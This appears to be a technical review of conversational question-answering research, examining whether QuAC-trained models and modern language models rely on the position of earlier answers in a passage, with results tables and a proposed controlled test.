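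PosHAE would convey almost the same information by adding one vector to the words of the first sentence and a different vector to the words of the second. But a language model has already been trained on ordinary text containing numbers and brackets, so it has less to learn when those are used instead.

On the full QuAC data, MarCQAp scored 70.2 and PosHAE 69.8, a difference that isn't statistically significant. With 1% of the data, MarCQAp scored 48.2, 7.7 points more than PosHAE. Its average gain was 13.6% on the small training sets and 19.6% on the unseen domains, where the best of the other six methods averaged 14.1%. Concatenation scored higher than MarCQAp on cooking (54.8 to 53.3) and films (52.0 to 51.8), but neither difference was significant.

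In one QuAC conversation about the scientist Ronald Ross, the student hears that Ross seemed to be in a constant feud and asks, "Any example of what you mean?" With all the training data, HAE, PosHAE and MarCQAp all picked a correct sentence about a personal vendetta. With 10% of the data, MarCQAp still found the sentence, but HAE and PosHAE replied that there was no answer. The two systems that read rewritten questions repeated an earlier answer with either amount of data, which none of the marker models did. This fits the idea that markers help models rule out text already used in earlier answers, though Gekhman and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method's success.

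This is good evidence that the form of PosHAE's markers caused much of its trouble. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings, because MarCQAp also marks only where an answer starts and ends, and it can show that two earlier answers overlap, whereas PosHAE assigns each word to a single turn.

The researchers also varied the inserted text, training each version on 10% of QuAC.

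| Inserted text | F1 | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no history) | 52.9 | |
| Unnumbered markers in random places | 53.8 | +1.7 |
| Unnumbered markers around earlier answers | 59.6 | +12.7 |
| Markers containing the whole earlier question | 59.2 | +11.9 |
| Markers containing the question's first word | 60.4 | +14.2 |
| Numbered markers (MarCQAp) | 61.3 | +15.9 |
| Numbered markers, with the history added as text | 61.5 | +16.3 |

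Unnumbered markers in the right places give 6.7 points of MarCQAp's 8.4-point gain. Adding all the earlier questions and answers as text gives another 0.2, which isn't significant. This resembles the finding of Chiang and colleagues that location alone recovers about four fifths of the gain from history on QuAC. But their location-only models received blanks in place of earlier answers, while MarCQAp gives the model both the words and their locations, so its gain could come from either.

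### When some of the history is wrong

The noisy-history test seems to contradict the results in the previous section. When Siblini and colleagues marked a model's own answers, HAE and PosHAE lost their advantage over plain BERT. In the noisy-history test, PosHAE scores 60.1 and MarCQAp scores 62.3, compared with 49.9 without history. These are gains of 20.4% and 24.9%. PosHAE's gain of 10.2 points is slightly larger than its 9.4-point gain on ordinary QuAC.

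The conversations come from Li and colleagues' evaluation, in which people asked four models new questions. Each questioner had therefore seen the answer that the marker covers, even if it was wrong. If a model wrongly gave an answer about the violinist's recordings, the person's next question may well have been about the recordings, and the marker would be in the right place. In Siblini and colleagues' test, the recorded question still followed the human answer. Wrong answers were also rarer in Li and colleagues' evaluation, since the judges accepted most of the models' answers.

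The way the researchers built the test probably favors markers too. They needed a correct answer for every question and had only the models' replies, so they kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly. All four models used the history, and two of them used markers. If those models tended to miss answers far from the last one, the test will contain too few such answers. PosHAE's result shows that markers can still work despite some wrong answers in a natural conversation. It provides little evidence about how well they work when an error sends the model to the wrong part of the passage and the next answer lies elsewhere.

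### A change of subject and a change of distance

MarCQAp's results could mean that information about location carries over to new subjects, and that only PosHAE's way of encoding it was fragile. Alternatively, consecutive answers may also be close together in the new conversations, as they are in QuAC, so a model could keep using a positional shortcut without scoring lower.

Distribution shift here can be a change in subject or in the distance between consecutive answers. A new subject brings new words and ideas into the passages and questions. A new distance means that the next answer lies further from the last one than it did in training, or in a different direction. In terms of Bayes' rule, a new subject mainly makes the likelihood harder to judge, while a new distance makes the old prior wrong. The repeat attack changes the distance but keeps the subject. The unseen domains change the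 subject but may leave the distance much as it was.

Reddy and colleagues found that consecutive answers in CoQA also tend to lie close together, so tests on its five domains can't show how well MarCQAp performs when answers are farther apart.

New subjects aren't PosHAE's only problem on CoQA. One of the five CoQA domains is Wikipedia, which is also the source of QuAC's passages, yet PosHAE gained only 3.5 points over the baseline there, compared with 9.4 on QuAC. The conversations differ in other ways, including length, as many of CoQA's run past the dozen or so questions at which QuAC's stop. Unless the researchers capped the turn numbers, PosHAE would have needed vectors for these later turns that it had never trained. This might help explain why HAE, which doesn't number the turns, did better than PosHAE on four of the five domains, although PosHAE was slightly ahead on Wikipedia.

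Averaging the published gains separately for the two sources gives a more detailed picture than the overall figures.

| Method | Average gain on CoQA's five domains (%) | Average gain on DoQA's three domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | +9.7 | +14.1 |
| Rewriting | +9.0 | −5.3 |
| HAE | +11.8 | −0.5 |
| PosHAE | +7.2 | +0.2 |
| MarCQAp | +22.9 | +14.2 |

MarCQAp's whole advantage over concatenation comes from CoQA, where consecutive answers are known to be close together. On DoQA, marking the earlier answers in the passage helps no more than supplying the conversation as text. This could be because the last answer's location is a weaker guide on DoQA. But DoQA's answers average 13 words, so a model can easily match their text to the passage, whereas it can't locate a "yes" or a common name from CoQA. Concatenation may therefore give the model the answers' locations on DoQA but not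 on CoQA. Rewriting does badly on DoQA without using any markers, so some of the difficulty there must have other causes.

The distances between DoQA's answers would help to settle this, but Campos and colleagues don't report them. They do report that users tend not to switch topics, and that 61% of the questions in a sample depended on the history. Fewer than 1% asked for further tips on the same topic, while 11% of QuAC's questions are of the "anything else?" type, which may favour answers in the next sentence. In their printed example, about keeping chopped onions in the fridge, the answers move from the post's third sentence to its fourth, then back to its first.

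The posts are also short, between 50 and 250 tokens. If two 13-word answers fell at random in a 150-word post, they would start about 46 words apart on average, compared with nearly 130 in a 400-word QuAC section. DoQA therefore has little room for long jumps, however its users behave. The dataset records where each answer lies, so the actual distances can be measured.

One result from Campos and colleagues separates the effect of a new subject from that of a new kind of conversation. They trained BERT with HAE on QuAC and then on the cooking conversations as well. Its score on cooking rose by 7.0 points, from 46.2 to 53.2. Its scores on travel and films, which it hadn't trained on, rose by similar amounts, from 42.7 to 50.8 and from 45.4 to 51.6. The researchers suggest that people write forum replies in a similar way whatever the subject. The users may also move through a reply in a similar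 way. Whatever the reason, changing the subject within one forum hurt performance little, and training on a thousand conversations from that forum recovered much of the performance lost in moving there from QuAC.

No published study seems to have applied the repeat attack to MarCQAp or sorted its results on the unseen domains by the distance between answers, either of which would test the dependence directly. One example hints that MarCQAp doesn't always choose an answer close to the earlier ones. A student asks whether the political scientist Norman Finkelstein had any other critics, and the passage names two who would be correct. MarCQAp chose the one further from the earlier answers, while HAE and PosHAE both answered incorrectly.

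Datasets with changes of topic don't offer a better test. In *TopiOCQA* (2021), a change of topic means that the answer lies in a different Wikipedia article from the previous one, which happens in 28% of the turns. After such a change, the last answer usually isn't in the passage, so there is nothing to mark. Gekhman and colleagues name this as a limit of all methods that mark answers in the passage. Without a marker, the model gets no help, but it also isn't misled by one in the wrong place.

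*TopiOCQA* did not test any such method. It found that history adds only two or three F1 points once a system has the right passage, raising one reader from 50.4 to 52.6 and another from 61.0 to 64.1. Finding the right passage settles much of what a follow-up question refers to. More recent work with the dataset also focuses on recognising changes of topic. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) uses language models to label each message as a continuation or a switch and to select the relevant earlier messages. *CompCQR* (2026) uses language models to write search queries, and reports that GPT-4.1-mini did at least as well after a change of topic as before, while the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B did slightly worse.

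## Whether language models that answer in free text show a similar dependence

A general language model receives the passage and the conversation as one text and writes its answer one word at a time. It has no answer markers and no start or end vectors, and it may never have trained on QuAC.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large benchmark, shows what QuAC looks like in this form. The prompt contains the article's title, background paragraph, section title and section text, followed by the earlier questions and answers, the current question and the word "Answer:". In a shortened example about Daffy Duck, the first question asks about his origin, and the answer is that he "first appeared in Porky's Duck Hunt". The next question asks what he was like in that episode, and the reference answer is "assertive, unrestrained, combative".

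The designers choose a question at random from a conversation and give the model at least two earlier question-answer pairs from the dataset, with gold answers. They also remove QuAC's special "no answer" text from the passage and accept replies such as "Not enough information" instead. They still score answers with F1.

### What could survive without markers

A language model that answers in free text can't use a rule that depends on the marker itself, and it can't have learned a preference from QuAC's conversations unless it trained on them. But the earlier answers in HELM's prompt are verbatim quotations from the passage, so the model can find a quotation there and continue from that point. It could learn this habit without seeing any QuAC conversations, because continuing a phrase that has appeared before is one of the easiest ways to predict the next word of ordinary text.

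A language model might also pick up a pattern from the positions of earlier answers in the conversation it is prompted with. If the first three answers are the first three sentences of the passage, the model could guess that the next answer is the fourth sentence. A span selector learns the usual distance between answers from thousands of training conversations.

A language model that answers in free text could still filter out earlier answers by tending not to repeat what the history already says. This filtering would depend on wording and meaning, so a good model should avoid the unmarked copies that misled FlowQA and BERT in the repeat attack.

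The experiment with FlanT5-large showed that a model that answers in free text can still learn to depend on the positions of earlier answers if its training data contain the pattern. Free text makes it harder to tell whether general models have a similar preference without such training. A reply can paraphrase two sentences at once, so it has no exact position in the passage, and a low F1 may reflect different wording instead of the wrong sentence.

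### Tests of other kinds of position

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how a language model's accuracy depends on the distance between consecutive answers in the same passage. Recent studies of position mostly measure it from the start or end of the prompt.

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) gave models long lists of records, such as flight search results, and moved the record with the answer between eight places. When the lists were 80,000 tokens long, performance varied by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral-large, and models tended to do better with later records. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, show less position bias on questions over several documents. A model without this bias could still favour the sentence after its last answer.

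Tests of multi-turn questions over retrieved documents are closer to QuAC, but they don't measure this distance either. *CMT-RAG* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks score each turn as a whole, without showing which part of the current question depends on which earlier one. Researchers would need to know that link, and where each answer appears in the text, to calculate the distance.

### Dependence on what earlier replies said

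There is much more evidence that language models depend on the content of their earlier replies. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. In one case, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes.

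They tested 15 models on six tasks in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Revealing the instruction gradually lowered scores by 39% on average compared with giving it all at once. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Across ten runs of each conversation, the models became less consistent more than they became less capable. Scores in their best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs grew by 112%.

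Laban and Hayashi found that models answer too early and then rely on those premature answers. In a further experiment that supports this, the user gave the information piece by piece, then restated it all as a list in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when the same list was the only message. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score by about 14 points.

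They also found that models give too much weight to the first and last turns. This positional effect concerns a turn's place in the conversation, rather than an earlier answer's location in a passage. Most of the six tasks have no passage in which an earlier answer could appear.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same method to 750 questions that require several facts. Without documents, the average F1 of ten models fell 17% in conversation, from 23.0 to 19.0. With retrieved documents, it fell 5.1 points, or 11.7%. Models can therefore do worse in conversation for reasons unrelated to where an answer appears in a text, so a lower multi-turn score doesn't by itself show that a model uses a positional shortcut.

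In a real conversation that Huang and colleagues collected for *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a user asks for code that uses a method called UMAP and later asks for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrongly copies a setting from its UMAP code into the new code. When its previous reply is removed, it writes correct code.

One study compared the full history with four shorter versions, using four models, including GPT-5.2. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense without any history. An automatic judge found that GPT-5.2 had carried over something harmful from an earlier reply in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%).

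To test whether length caused the problem, they replaced the model's earlier replies in 96 of those turns with unrelated text of the same length. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them. This is good evidence against length as the cause, but the replacement partly guaranteed the result, because a model can't carry over a setting that has been removed. Some of the turns might also have passed on a second attempt with the original history, so rerunning them unchanged would be a useful control.

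Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, varied both the content and the length of the conversation before a question. They asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, either immediately or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns of conversation. Those turns were procedural, on the topic of the question, vague, or designed to push the model towards the wrong answer.

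All three models became more accurate as the conversation grew when the talk was procedural, but when it was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with length and said "I don't know" less often. The last message contains only the BoolQ question, without its passage, so the experiment does not test whether the models rely on the positions of earlier answers in a passage.

### How much training can change

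Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail in these conversations because they misjudge what the user wants, not because they lack ability. A training experiment by Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, supports at least the claim that the models don't lack ability. They first trained models to wait or ask for missing details, then used each model as its own teacher. The teacher saw all the pieces in one message, while the student saw them over several turns. Training moved the student's word probabilities in the final answer towards the teacher's.

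The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Model | All pieces in one message, before training | Several turns, before training | Several turns, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap, but it lowered the smallest model's score when all the pieces were in one message, from 60.2 to 52.6.

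Training on the model's own earlier replies helped, as it did for the QuAC models trained on predicted history. For Llama-3.1-8B, learning to wait raised accuracy from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the teacher raised it to 60.0 when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7 when the student wrote them. Chen and colleagues simulated a cooperative user who never changed the goal, so the gains may be smaller with real people.

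In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) label each earlier message as "confirmed" or "uncertain" before the final answer, without retraining the model. The label depends on a relevance score, a fifth of which comes from the message's position in the conversation. Messages in the middle score highest on position, to compensate for the models giving them too little weight. The method improved average scores for all nine combinations of model and task.

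The gap also varies between models. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare each model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request without the conversation. If the conversation neither helped nor harmed a model, its replies in conversation would win half the time. GPT-5 Chat's won 40.2% of the comparisons and GPT-5.2's won 47.6%. Every request made sense by itself, so the test measures distraction by earlier turns but leaves out the follow-up questions for which location matters most.

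### Retrieval and the last answer's words

When a system must first search a large collection for the right passage, the content of the last answer can have much the same effect as a marker. *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, by Kim and Kim, gives an example in which earlier answers mention Russia and the World Cup. The retriever searches for passages about those topics and ignores the current question, which is about winning the tournament.

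That retriever was trained on conversations, but Kim and Kim found the same shortcut with BM25, a keyword search that needs no training. The table shows how often BM25 placed the right passage in its top ten results. The last row uses a question that another model has rewritten to make sense on its own.

| Text given to BM25 | All questions (%) | Same topic (%) | New topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
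| History and current question | 65.1 | 90.8 | 36.3 |
| History only | 58.4 | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Rewritten question only | 50.5 | 65.7 | 52.8 |

When the topic stays the same, leaving the current question out of the search lowers the success rate by only half a point. Searching with the last answer alone finds the right passage for 46.4% of all questions. But after a change of topic, searching with the whole conversation does 16.5 points worse than searching with the rewritten question.

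BM25 matches words and has no information about where the last answer was, but the last answer's words lead it back to the passage they came from or to similar ones. This works while people stay on a subject, just as looking near the last answer works within a QuAC passage. If the results don't include the right passage, a language model that reads them can't correct the error.

*Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) also finds that the value of history depends on the conversation. Retrieval improved with each turn on CoQA but steadily worsened on TopiOCQA, where topics change. On QuAC and DoQA, it changed little over the first five turns.

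Handa and Azad compared searching with all of the user's messages to searching with only the latest one. Using all of them worked better for six of their seven retrieval methods. The exception was BM25, which lost 6.5 points with all the messages and 3.6 with only the latest. The messages in each conversation build up a single question, so the earlier ones remain relevant, but their words can still hurt a keyword search like BM25.

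### A baseline that knows only the position

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowing When Not to Answer* how easily position can account for a good score. They asked whether a language model's internal state reveals that the user hasn't yet given enough information. They built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task's requirements one turn at a time. They labelled the 1,661 user turns "underspecified" until the model had everything it needed, and "answerable" from then on. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to predict these labels.

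They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen underspecified turn gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a conversation has five turns and the fourth supplies the last necessary fact. Turns 1 to 3 are underspecified and turns 4 and 5 are answerable, which makes six pairs to compare. A rule that scores earlier turns higher ranks all six pairs correctly.

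The probes scored between 0.925 and 0.935 in four models. A turn's relative position in the conversation predicted the labels as well as the probes did, scoring 0.934 on its own, even though about a fifth of the conversations supplied everything early so that position would not determine the label.

Kamiński and colleagues therefore also compared turns with the same number, such as all the third turns. The probes' scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.86. A classifier that used only the words of the user's messages did about as well as the probes did on average.

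These results show that a high probe score is weak evidence of anything beyond position until the researcher has checked what position alone can predict. Choi and colleagues' transition matrix provided that check for QuAC, and tests of current models need an equivalent. The results don't show that the probes read off the position, because a model in the middle of a conversation has no access to the number of turns that remain.

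### A test for current models

One could test for a positional shortcut in a current model by moving only the sentence that contains the previous answer. The passage could be 20 short sentences about the invented violinist, written so that their order doesn't affect their meaning. Sentence 15 says that her recordings won several prizes. Sentence 5, a decoy, says that critics in Rome named her concert the best of the year.

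The history contains one question, about where she toured, and its correct answer. The sentence with that answer comes fourth in one version of the passage and fourteenth in the other, where it swaps positions with an unrelated sentence of equal length. The model then gets the question "Did she receive any prizes for her recordings?"

The right sentence and the decoy never move, so a bias towards the start or end of the prompt affects both versions equally. The history also has the same words in both, which means that its content can't explain a difference. Let D(4) and D(14) be the percentages of replies that use the decoy in the two versions. The effect of location is

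effect = [D(4) − D(14)] with history − [D(4) − D(14)] without history

Subtracting the second bracket removes any effect that moving the sentence has by itself. If the decoy rates were 12% and 5% with the history, and 6% and 5% without it, the effect would be 7 − 1 = 6 percentage points. With 1,000 such passages and rates of about 10%, the margin of error would be roughly four percentage points.

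Three variations would show where an effect comes from:

- Keep every sentence in place but change the previous question and answer, for example from her tour to her record company. This measures the effect of content.
- Paraphrase the previous answer in the history. If the effect of location disappears, the model was finding the place by matching words.
- Add earlier turns whose answers either follow the order of the passage or jump around in it. If the effect is stronger after an orderly conversation, the model is picking up the pattern from the prompt.

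The test should also include the vaguer question "Did she receive any prizes?", for which it is reasonable to favour the sentence near the last answer. A model that uses location sensibly should favour that sentence only for the vague question. If it also does so for the precise one, it has a positional shortcut.

Invented passages prevent a model from answering from memory, as it might with QuAC's Wikipedia articles. Each sentence should contain a distinctive detail, so that a reader can tell which sentence a free-text answer came from. The strongest models may never choose the decoy in a 20-sentence passage. That would be weak evidence that they don't depend on the positions of earlier answers, unless they also avoided more tempting decoys in longer passages.

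Researchers could then look for the same pattern in natural conversations. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) provide 110 human-created conversations averaging 7.7 turns, and report that even strong systems struggle with later turns and with questions that don't make sense alone. To use these conversations, researchers would first have to mark where each answer lies in its source. Questions with near and far answers may also differ in difficulty, as they do in QuAC, so natural conversations could support the controlled test but not replace it.
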